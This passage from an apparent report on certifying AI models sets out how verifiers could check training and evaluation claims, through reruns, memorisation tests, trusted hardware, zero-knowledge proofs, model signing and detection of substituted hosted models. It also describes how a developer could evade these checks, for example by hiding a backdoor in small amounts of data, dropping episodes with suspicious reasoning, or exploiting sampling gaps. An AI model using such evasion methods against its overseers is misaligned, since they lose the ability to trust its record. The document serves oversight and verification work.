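Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a small random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment on the same data. If the developer changes one character in one example, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the examples. The developer cannot design an example to suit the weights at a particular moment, because it cannot know those weights until it has fixed all the data.

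The verifier also needs a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly memorises what it has just read. They measure this for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*:

> memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

Memorisation of an example is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then fades. If a developer claims that the model trained on certain documents between its ninth and tenth checkpoints, the verifier can look for a jump in memorisation at the tenth, which would appear as a drop in loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) on those documents.

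The researchers tested this on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps. They simulated a developer that joined the start of one run to the end of another, and one that made up checkpoints by averaging real ones. The memorisation test caught both. It needed only 1% of the examples and used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any steps that the verifier decided to rerun.

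The test cannot reveal extra data, because the verifier cannot ask about documents it does not know exist. The verifier can, however, look for stretches where the weights moved unusually far and rerun those. This worked when the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of a run on web pages. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few places undetected. That could be enough to include a copyrighted book, or a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it sees a secret phrase.

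Their scheme also does not cover reinforcement learning, the subject of claim A. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training episodes during training, so there is no finished dataset from which to derive the seed. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, which few frontier developers would hand over. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.

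### How many segments to check

Rerunning training is expensive, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. Suppose a developer has falsified a share *f* of a run's segments, and the verifier checks *k* of them. Each check misses the falsified segments with probability 1 − *f*, so:

> P(at least one falsified segment in the sample) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of segments are false and the verifier checks 60 at random, the probability that at least one of those checked is false is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The length of the run hardly affects this probability. In a run of 2,000 equal segments, 60 checks would repeat 3% of the training.

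Real checks are less reliable than the formula implies, because the verifier may rerun a false segment and still accept it as within tolerance. If the verifier recognises a false segment only 80% of the time, the effective *f* falls from 5% to 4%, and 60 checks have about a 91% chance of detecting at least one false segment.

The developer also must not know in advance which segments the verifier will check, so the certifier should draw them only after the developer has committed to the whole transcript. Jia and colleagues propose checking the largest movements, where a crude forgery is most likely to show, but a developer that knows this rule can keep its changes small. A sensible verifier would therefore check a random sample as well.

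A verifier cannot settle claim A by checking a sample of segments, just as it cannot by reading a sample of grader inputs. If only one of 2,000 segments is false, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it, and the verifier would have to check 1,900 to raise that chance to 95%.

### Training that repeats exactly

Verifiers would not need a tolerance if every machine produced exactly the same answer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposed rounding intermediate results so that small differences cannot build up. More recent projects have tried to remove the differences altogether.

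The most ambitious project comes from Gensyn, a company that works on verifiable AI training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that performs every addition in a fixed order on every chip. The software also fixes how the chips combine multiplication with addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, how they generate random numbers and the order in which they read the data. The team used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on about 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The training took about 28 days on 48 GPUs, and the software recorded a hash of the model's state at every step.

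Anyone can now rerun a step on a single GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip, and should get the same result to the last digit. The software does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. Based on the published figures, a step took the cluster about 30 seconds, so one GPU of the same type would need about 24 minutes. Rerunning all of the roughly 81,000 steps would take that GPU more than three and a half years, so Gensyn's approach is to have many volunteers check a few steps each.

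Donaghy and colleagues write that the training run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. But the hash is convincing only to people who have rerun the steps themselves or trust those who did. If volunteers check 5% of the steps, a developer that altered one step has a 95% chance of going undetected.

The exact arithmetic also made training about five times slower than well-optimised ordinary training on the same machines. To limit the delay, the team stored many of the model's numbers as small integers, and the finished model predicted text slightly less well than a comparison model trained normally. A frontier company would be very unlikely to accept that slowdown to get a certificate.

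*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a much smaller overhead for fine-tuning. Its software reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and made most runs 9% to 11% slower. The gap between the two projects may be partly because Gensyn requires identical results across very different chips. The fine-tuning runs were also short, at 300 steps each. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, limit the overhead by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns. They tested this on models of up to 2 billion parameters and report little extra work for the trainer.

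### What a rerun could show about claim A

The runs that Jia, Choi, Donaghy and their colleagues checked involved image classification or ordinary language-model training. If someone extended exact reruns to reinforcement learning, a certifier could use them to test the developer's logs. The developer would first commit to every episode, grader input and score, and to the weights before and after each update. For each update it picked, the certifier would then:

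1. run the committed code that builds the grader's input, and check that it produces the committed text
2. give that text to the grader, and check that it returns the recorded score
3. recompute the change in the weights from the recorded scores, and compare it with the next checkpoint

Building the grader's input is ordinary text handling that gives the same result on any machine, so the certifier could repeat that check for every episode with little compute. The other two checks make a false log harder to maintain. If a hidden grader had changed the scores, training on the logged scores would not reproduce the recorded weights. If the listed grader had secretly been given the chain of thought, it would often give a different score when rerun on the answer alone.

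A developer could still discard episodes with suspicious reasoning before committing to the rest, and the remaining episodes, scores and weights would be consistent. To catch this, the certifier would have to regenerate the episodes from committed random seeds and see which were missing. That would take a lot of computing, because generating episodes accounts for much of the computation in reinforcement learning.

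### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to see or change what happens inside. When the TEE starts, the chip produces a hardware attestation, a signed report containing the hash of the software loaded into the TEE.

RFC 9334, a 2023 internet standards document, names the parties involved. Its "attester" is a machine, whereas in certification the certifier attests.

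| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who might fill it for claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about the software it is running | The machine that runs the hazard test |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing key | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that approved software should have | The scheme owner, for the test software |
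| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those hashes and reports the result | The certifier |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A customer or insurer |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things to check in an attestation report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the software's hash must match an approved one, and the report must contain a random number that the checker has just sent. The random number stops a developer from reusing an old report after changing the software.

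Everyone who relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to trust the company that designed it. Researchers have broken some hardware protections, so a certifier should accept reports only from hardware and firmware that have no known unfixed flaws.

For claim A, a developer could use a TEE to run the small program that builds the grader's input. The signed reports would show that only this program had prepared every text that passed through the TEE. They would not cover text that reached a grader by another route, so the certifier would still need a full list of the graders.

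### Attestable Audits

TEEs are better suited to claim B, because an evaluation is a short job with a definite beginning and end. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge using Amazon's version of the technology. It works in three steps:

1. **Preparation.** The developer encrypts its model and sends it to a TEE, which makes a smaller copy by storing the weights less precisely. The TEE signs a report containing the hashes of both versions. The developer can skip this step if the full model fits.
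2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test software and questions. Each first checks the TEE's own report. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed report that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model for customers and shuts down if its hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, the customer receives a signed report linking the answer to the audited model and its score.

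The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train on them, and the auditor can reuse them. This would be valuable for a hazard test, whose questions have to stay secret.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat includes attempts to provoke offensive replies. Amazon's TEEs use an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, so they had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each. They compared the results with those from the same compressed model outside a TEE and from a 16-bit version on a GPU.

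| Measure | Processor with TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but the prices they list imply about 48 times. Their figure matches the cost of using the processor without a TEE. Most of the overhead therefore comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a machine that cost twice as much. The researchers expect an overhead as low as five times on GPUs that support TEEs.

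For a small model, even the prototype's cost would not matter much. A hazard test with 200 questions, ten attempts at each and 500 tokens per attempt would use a million tokens, which would cost $58 in the TEE and $1.20 on the GPU. The delay would be a bigger problem, since the test would take about six days in the TEE and an hour and a half on the GPU. But a frontier model is too large for one GPU, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, the protected GPUs they considered could not yet run one model together.

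The preparation step also creates a problem for claim B. The TEE tests the compressed copy, while the developer may release the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest treating the copy's score as a good approximation, but the copy scored 51.4% on MMLU and the fuller version 58.9%. They attribute the difference to the compression and to how much text each version could process at once. A similar gap on a hazard test could move a model across the alarm threshold. Under the draft criteria for claim B, the developer would have to release the compressed copy or test the full model.

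To avoid depending on one manufacturer, a certifier can repeat the audit on several companies' TEEs and let relying parties choose which to trust. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but puts the secrets at greater risk, since a flaw in any one TEE could leak the weights and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The developer's software turns the computation into a huge set of equations, and the verifier checks relations between them at randomly chosen points. A false result would almost certainly fail these checks. The verifier does not have to repeat the computation or trust a chip manufacturer.

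In principle, a developer could use this method to prove that it trained a model on committed data with committed code. But training is long and involves random choices, and each step depends on the one before, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains. The proof has to cover every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs that earlier projects had reported:

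| System | Largest model listed | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 parameters | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million parameters | About 5½ minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million parameters | About 15 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take more than two years, even for a model about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B. No frontier developer could prove its training this way with current methods.

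A developer may be able to prove something narrower about claim A. In ZKAudit, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function on the committed material, with a proof that it is correct. The function could search the grader's inputs for passages from the chain of thought. Proving that a text search found no matches should be far easier than proving a training run, and the developer could keep its logs secret. The result would still depend on those logs being complete and accurate.

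An evaluation is much easier to prove than training, because the model only has to process a text and produce an output. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service that returns a proof with each answer. The service splits the computation into small pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs. It can reuse the part of the work that concerns the weights.

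Liang and colleagues apply the idea to audits. Their system proves the result of an evaluation, although its name refers to a proof of training. First, the auditor fixes the scoring rule and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model on the questions and returns the score with a proof.

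Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof for one text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, the largest size they considered. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which would take about half an hour for the largest model.

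Those figures are promising but incomplete, because the researchers timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the results instead of timing a whole proof on a real model. At 131 seconds per question, a test with 200 short multiple-choice questions would take a little over seven hours. Tasks on which a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens would take far longer, because the part of the proof that requires the most computation compares every token with every other one. Bicakci thinks such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

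The proof also applies to a copy of the model whose weights the software has rounded to whole numbers. This raises the same difficulty for claim B as the compressed copy in Attestable Audits. The developer sees the auditor's questions once it has committed, so the certifier would need new questions for the next model.

### What each method shows

None of these methods shows that the criteria were well chosen or that no unrecorded run took place. The certifier still needs usage records and staff interviews to look for unrecorded runs. It also has to confirm that customers receive the same weights it checked, perhaps by having the developer sign the released model.

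| Method | Claim A (no grader saw the chain of thought) | Claim B (the hazard test was run as described) | Largest model and cost in the work above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The developer has not changed its logs since it deposited their hashes | The developer fixed the weights and scoring rule before the test | Any size; hashing added about 6 seconds to each OPEN-1B step |
| Reruns within a tolerance | The sampled segments probably followed the recorded data and settings; the scheme of Choi and colleagues excludes reinforcement learning | Nothing about the test, though they can link the checkpoint to its training history | 1 billion parameters; 1.3% of training cost, plus any reruns |
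| Exact reruns | The sampled updates followed from the recorded episodes and scores, if the method can be extended to reinforcement learning | The same weights, software and seed give the same score again | 14 billion parameters at 9–11% extra time; 1.6 billion at about five times the time |
| Trusted execution environment | An approved program prepared every grader input that passed through it | The model with this hash got this score on this test, with these settings | 8 billion parameters; about 48 times the cost of a GPU |
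| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The recorded run followed the committed code and data | Nothing about the test | 10.1 million parameters; about 15 minutes per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of evaluation | Nothing about training | The committed weights get this score on questions chosen afterwards | 13 billion parameters; an estimated 131 seconds per 512 tokens |

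## How a certificate is tied to one model and kept current

Suppose a certifier checks claims A and B for one version of a model in March, and a bank starts using the model in September. The bank needs to know whether it is using the version the certifier examined, and whether any changes the developer has made since March affect the claims. The bank can check the version itself if it downloads the model, but if the model runs on someone else's servers, the bank sees only the text that comes back.

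### Signing a downloadable model

The bank can hash the files it downloaded and compare the results with the hashes on the certificate. It should get the certificate from the certifier's own register, because someone who replaced the model on a download page could also replace the hashes printed next to it.

Digital signatures make this kind of substitution harder. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If someone alters the signed file, the check fails, and a forger can't produce a new signature without the private key.

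*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. OpenSSF is a foundation that works on open-source software security. A large model usually comes as many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list, so one signature covers them all. It stores the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

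Signing all of a model's files together is useful because someone could change the model's behavior by editing its settings and leaving the weights alone. But correcting a typo in the model's description file also invalidates the signature. The certificate should therefore state which files matter, so that anyone verifying the model can check the hashes of those files. It may also need to list several hashes for the same weights, because saving them in another file format changes the hash even if every number stays the same.

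The bank also has to know whose signature to expect. OMS accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that many organisations' security policies discourage them. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an online account. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the command for checking a model against a named account. Users of IBM's Granite models, for example, check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com, according to IBM's *Signature verification*. NVIDIA says it signs each model version in the OMS format.

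IBM's signature shows that the files came from IBM and that nobody has altered them since. It would be just as valid on a model IBM had trained in breach of claim A. The certifier therefore has to sign its own statement naming the claim, the edition of the criteria and the hashes of the files it examined.

### Signed records of how a model was built

SLSA is a set of rules for recording how someone built a piece of software. A SLSA provenance record lists who built the package, what process they used and what the main inputs were. SLSA's *Build* grades these records by how hard they are to forge:

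- At Build L1, a record exists. It helps to catch honest mistakes but is trivial to forge.
- At Build L2, a hosted build platform writes and signs the record. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one.
- At Build L3, the platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing keys away from the steps that its users define. Forging the record is beyond most attackers.

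For a training run, the main inputs would be the data, code, settings and starting checkpoint. A record for claim A should also list every grader. Build L3 would make it hard for a rogue engineer to hide a grader, but it gives weaker protection against a dishonest company, because a frontier developer that trains on its own cluster controls the platform that signs the record. A certifier would need to inspect that platform or hold the signing key.

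Another project, in-toto, supplies a standard form for such records. An in-toto statement lists files and their hashes, followed by whatever the signer wants to state about them. Engineers call these statements attestations, even when no independent party has reviewed them. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that produces OMS signatures, uses this form.

A developer posting as ralphbean on the project's GitHub page points out that SLSA records and lists of a model's components can take the same form, and asks how to link them to the model's signature. Without a link, a dishonest company could show customers a genuine signature for one version and a genuine build record for another. A certifier can prevent this by requiring every statement to list the same file hashes.

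| Tool | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | The hash of each file in a model, and a signature over the whole list | How the developer trained the model |
| Sigstore | Which account signed, and when | Whether the account holder is honest |
| in-toto | A signer's statement about files with particular hashes | Whether the statement is true |
| SLSA provenance | Who built the files, by what process and from which inputs | Whether the owner of the build platform falsified the record |

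### Models behind an online service

A customer of an online service doesn't have the model file and so can't hash it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises one model but, intentionally or not, answers with another, such as an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. The provider may also be a hosting company that has no agreement with the certifier. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors, like customers, typically see only the user-facing interface.

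*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether the returned text alone can reveal that a service has substituted a different model. The tester, who needs a copy of the genuine model's weights, sends the service 200 prompts and measures how improbable each answer would be if the genuine model had written it.

Honest hosts complicate the test because they run the same model differently. One may make its word choices more random, while another penalises repetition or adds a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These choices tend to make the whole batch of answers more or less probable. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that stay improbable at any level of randomness. The test gives each answer a score:

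> z = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so unlikely text has high surprisal. The tester picks the level of randomness that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The tester flags the host if the count exceeds a threshold set by running the genuine model under many legitimate settings.

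In trials on 26 honest hosts of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, the test wrongly flagged each host at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings.

The hardest substitute to detect was an earlier Qwen release of the same size. With short answers and fixed settings, the test detected one host's copy 33% of the time. With ordinary user settings, it never detected the copy on Qwen's own platform at a 10% substitution rate, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is a serious weakness for certification, because a developer that updates a certified model without disclosing it is replacing it with a similar model.

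Four independent tests would raise a 33% chance of detection to 80%, and each test cost the researchers less than $0.16 in service charges. But the worst false-alarm rate under those settings was 3.5%, which would give a host tested weekly an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The certifier should therefore inspect a flagged host's servers before acting against anyone.

The researchers also counted hosts that store the weights in a compressed 8-bit format as honest. That is reasonable for customers checking whether they got the model they paid for, but the compressed files would not match the hash on a certificate for claim B.

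Outsiders can't run the test on a closed model such as Claude because they don't have the weights. The certifier could run it if the developer granted access. Otherwise, customers have to trust the provider unless it supplies a hardware attestation that includes the hash of the weights used to produce each answer.

### Changes that matter to claims A and B

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety configuration and route of deployment, and to define which changes require a new evaluation. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger one. The triggers are easier to decide for narrow claims like A and B.

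| Change | Claim A (no grader saw the chain of thought) | Claim B (the hazard test was run as described) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The certifier examines the new training | The developer repeats the test on the new weights |
| Compression | Still true if the process involved no training; the certifier confirms which model the compressed copy came from | The developer repeats the test on the compressed copy |
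| New system prompt | No effect | Still true, but the score may not describe the product |
| New tools | No effect | Still true, but the score may understate what the product can do |
| Changed filters outside the model | No effect | No effect, because the filters were off during the test |
| Changed refusals inside the model | Same as further training | Same as further training |

A developer might fine-tune a certified model for a day to make it more polite. The certifier has already checked the earlier runs for claim A, so it needs to examine only that day's work, including how the developer chose any examples of reasoning. For claim B, the score was measured on the old weights, and even a day of training could change it.

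Compression leaves the training history unchanged. If the conversion is repeatable, the certifier can compress the certified weights itself and check that the hash matches that of the developer's compressed model. For claim B the developer needs a new score, because compression can lower performance. In the Cambridge experiment, the compressed Llama model did worse than the fuller version.

New tools are easy to overlook because adding them doesn't change the model's weights or hash. Suppose a model scored 31% on questions about nerve agents without internet access, and the developer later lets it search the web. Claim B is still true, but a customer who relies on the 31% might badly underestimate what the product can now do. The certificate already lists the tools used in the test, so the developer should have to tell the certifier when the product gains others.

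Changing a filter doesn't affect the result of a test that the developer ran with filters off. A customer may still care a lot about the change, particularly if the model scored above the alarm threshold and the filter kept users from getting dangerous answers. That customer needs a separate claim about the filters.

### Chain of custody for data and derived models

Certifiers of cocoa and timber have long dealt with products that change hands and get mixed. Certified cocoa beans may pass through traders, grinders and factories before they become chocolate. A chain of custody controls the beans and the information about them at each step. ISO's *Chain of custody* (ISO 22095, 2020) defines five types of chain of custody. The table shows how each applies to cocoa and to training data.

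| Version | Certified cocoa | Licensed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | All the beans come from one certified farm and stay separate from others | All the recordings come from one named record label |
| Segregated | Beans from several certified farms may mix, but only with each other | Every recording has a licence, from any number of owners |
| Controlled blending | Certified and ordinary beans mix in a known proportion | 70% of the recordings have a licence |
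| Mass balance | Beans mix freely, and the maker sells only as much "certified" chocolate as its certified beans could have produced | A developer trains four models on a pool of data that is one-quarter licensed, and labels one model "licensed" |
| Book and claim | The maker buys credits from certified farms and uses any beans it likes | A developer buys licences for as much music as it needs and trains on other music |

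ISO distinguishes buyers who expect the item itself to have the promised quality from those who are satisfied if the market as a whole delivers it. A shopper who wants cocoa farmers to earn more may accept mass balance, because her purchase supports certified farms even if her own chocolate bar contains none of their beans. But a singer who doesn't want her voice in a model gains nothing from a licensing credit. A segregated system suits her better, such as Fairly Trained's rule that all training data must fall into an approved category.

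Mass balance also depends on the material being used up. The mass balance part of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) has rules against counting the same input twice. A tonne of certified beans can make only a limited amount of chocolate, but a developer can train a hundred models on the same licensed recordings. A scheme owner would have to invent a limit on how many models one licence could cover. The standard also warns that companies apply mass balance in different ways, which may confuse people and make it less credible.

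Certifiers can still set minimum requirements for uncertified inputs. ISEAL's *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* describes 2025 guidance that adds this approach, called "controlled mass balance". For training data, a scheme might let developers mix licensed recordings with other lawfully obtained ones, but exclude pirated copies.

Claim A needs an identity-preserved or segregated system. The claim is about how the developer made the model. ISO gives a similar example, the absence of child labour, which normally leaves no trace in the product. A system that allowed mixing would defeat the claim, because one exposed training run affects the weights that every customer uses.

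Many models are made from other models, and whether a claim carries over to the new model depends on the claim. If a company fine-tunes a certified model, the new model's record should name the original by its hash and describe the new training. A company might also merge two models by averaging their weights. If both satisfy claim A and the merging involves no further training, the merged model satisfies it too. If one of them is uncertified, the certifier can't support claim A for the merged model. Claim B doesn't apply to a fine-tuned or merged model until someone tests the new weights.

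Other developers train a new model on answers written by an existing one, often called the teacher. The draft criteria for claim A cover any model that supplied examples of reasoning. A certified teacher satisfies that part of the criteria, but the certifier still has to check the new model's own reinforcement learning. The developer must also show which model wrote the examples. This is hard if the examples were bought through an online service, so the developer should ask the service for signed records at the time of purchase.

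Under ISO's rules, a company may use the same version of the chain of custody as its supplier or a weaker one, but not a stronger one. If only 70% of a teacher model's training data was licensed, a developer that trains on the teacher's answers could not advertise a fully licensed model. A scheme owner could adopt this rule for AI, but the standard does not apply to services as final products, so the scheme would need its own wording for models that customers reach only online.

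### Surveillance after the certificate

Management system certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, normally run for three years. European Accreditation (2026), which represents Europe's national accreditation bodies, was asked about certifiers that issued one-year certificates, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit. It answered that the expiry date has to follow the full certification cycle.

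During those three years, certifiers make surveillance visits. A rule quoted by IAF, the international forum for accreditation bodies, requires at least one visit each calendar year except the renewal year, with the first within 12 months of certification. In India, according to BIS's *Surveillance*, a renewal audit replaces the third-year visit. European Accreditation (2022) says each visit must cover the client's operations as well as its paperwork. European Accreditation (2019) allows a late visit only as an exception, and mentions suspension as one possible response. Certifiers may not keep to such schedules. TRUSTe, for example, skipped many of the annual checks it had promised.

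Certifiers also rely on clients to report changes. A Keyn Certification contract clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Certification Changes Clause in Contracts*, requires clients to promptly report significant changes, including changes of process, ownership, scope or management. Keyn may respond with a special audit or an unannounced visit. For products, ISO/IEC 17065, as reproduced by IECEx, requires a contract under which anything still in production must keep meeting the requirements. This requirement suits a factory that makes the same fire extinguisher for years better than a developer that keeps replacing its model.

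In 2026, frontier developers released new models weeks or months apart. A developer that released one every six weeks would release about 26 during a three-year certificate, and eight or nine between annual visits. The calendar-year rule could allow visits 23 months apart, in January of one year and December of the next. An interval like that is much too long for claims A and B, though it may be tolerable for a company's policies, which change slowly.

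Brundage and colleagues propose that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously. For an online service, this software could hash the weights whenever a server loads them and report the result to the certifier.

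If a host serves the wrong version for two weeks in a year, a single check on a random day has about a 4% chance of falling within that period. With twelve independent random checks, the chance that at least one does is about 38%. Automatic reports could reveal the change on the first day, if the host can't falsify them. A visiting auditor might also find it later in the server logs, if the host keeps them.

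### Expiry by date and expiry by event

An expiry date is easy to understand and works even if the developer hides a change, but it can leave an outdated certificate in force for months. It can also end a certificate whose claim is still true. Claim A, for example, concerns training that has already finished, so time can't make it false. An expiry date is still useful for Claim A because the developer will eventually delete the logs, and after that the certifier couldn't investigate a new allegation. So the certificate could last as long as the developer has to keep the logs.

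Claim B is also about the past, but its score becomes less informative with age. Testers may find better prompts or build better tools, so the same weights might score 31% this year and 45% next year. A one-year limit seems reasonable, unless a law sets another period.

Under expiry by event, a certificate lapses or comes under review when something relevant changes. In the version Brundage and colleagues call "live certification", the certifier keeps a current record of the assumptions behind the certificate, and flags or downgrades the certificate after a material change. They compare this with aviation, where organisations must seek an amendment to their certificate if changes mean they no longer meet its requirements.

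Someone has to notice a change and decide whether it matters. A developer that makes this decision itself has a reason to call every change minor. Hashes avoid the problem for weights, because a changed file no longer matches the hash on the certificate. For tools, prompts and filters, the scheme owner has to list in advance which changes count. That list can also be too strict. If the certifier reopened a certificate every time an engineer reworded the system prompt, it would have little time for serious changes, and customers would soon ignore the warnings.

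For claims A and B, I would use both kinds of expiry. The certificate would cover only files with the listed hashes, end on a fixed date, and require the developer to report new tools or newly discovered errors. Every new version would need its own certificate. For claim A, this would be less expensive than the pace of releases in 2026 suggests, because a certifier that has examined the ten reinforcement learning runs behind one version would only have to examine the eleventh run for the next.

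## How a certificate is suspended or revoked

A certifier may discover that a certificate is wrong long before it expires. The evidence could come from a surveillance audit, a complaint or the developer's own engineers. The certifier then has to decide how quickly to act, and people who rely on the certificate need a way to find out about the problem.

### The ordinary procedure

Certifiers usually call revocation "withdrawal", as in DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*. DNV certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and other certifiers that follow the standard use much the same rules. BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* gives three grounds for suspension: the client's system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, the client won't allow audits as often as required, or the client asks for it.

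A typical case goes like this:

1. The certifier tells the client about the problem and asks for a response.
2. If the response is inadequate, the certifier suspends the certificate. It sends the client a letter with the start date, the reason and the right to appeal.
3. The client stops advertising the certificate and tries to fix the problem, normally within six months.
4. The certifier checks the repair. It then restores the certificate, narrows its scope to what still complies, or withdraws it.
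5. The certifier updates its public record. After a withdrawal, the client has to remove the mark.

In serious cases, DNV can withdraw a certificate without suspending it first. It normally allows 21 days for an appeal. For products and processes, ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012) also lets a certifier keep a certificate in force under conditions, such as more frequent checks. People who took no part in the original certification must decide any appeal or approve the decision on it.

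Certifiers differ over what the public should learn during an appeal. IOAS, which accredits organic certifiers, does not enforce or publish a sanction until the appeal is over, according to its *Sanctions & Withdrawals*. This protects a certifier from losing customers over a mistaken sanction, but customers may keep relying on a certifier that IOAS has already decided to suspend.

Accreditation bodies can also suspend or remove the certifier itself. Some laws add their own grounds, including California's for AI auditors and the EU's for certificates. UKAS's *Sanctions* gives three months as the usual length of a suspension and nine as the maximum. These sanctions seem to be rare. From July to September 2026, UKAS fully suspended five organisations against their will, only one of which was a certification body. A customer that has done nothing wrong can lose its certificate because of its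 certifier. For example, ALS's *Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction* lists the end of ALS's own certification work as a reason to withdraw its clients' certificates.

### How browsers learn that a certificate is bad

Website certificates are the best-documented case of revocation, because the companies that issue them have to explain their mistakes in public. When a browser opens a website, the site sends it a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to its public key. A certificate authority (CA) issues this file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browser makers keep lists of the CAs they trust.

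If a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority (CA), all of the CA's customers eventually need new certificates, including those whose certificates were accurate. Only one customer needs a replacement when the CA revokes a single certificate.

CAs and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. In urgent cases, such as when the customer requests revocation in writing, a CA must revoke the certificate within 24 hours (CA/Browser Forum, 2018). Wilson (2024) explains in *Revocation Timelines* that a CA has five days to revoke a certificate after learning that it was issued in breach of the rules, and that CAs had recently missed this deadline many times.

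Certificate authorities may not suspend website certificates. Mozilla's *Banned Revocation Reasons* includes "certificateHold", the technical term for a suspension. A website can often get a new certificate within minutes, so it has little use for suspension. An AI developer might wait months for a new audit, which makes suspension much more useful.

The oldest way to announce a revocation is a revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that the certificate authority (CA) has revoked. Browsers download the file, but it can grow very long, and a browser's copy may be days old. An online status check is more current. The browser sends a certificate's serial number to the CA, which answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

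Online checks slow down browsing, because one page may load material from dozens of sites, each with its own certificate. They also show the CA which sites a person visits. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), these queries often time out, and browsers may abandon them. Many browsers therefore loaded the page if no answer came. This made the check nearly useless against an attacker who controlled the victim's connection, because the attacker could block the query.

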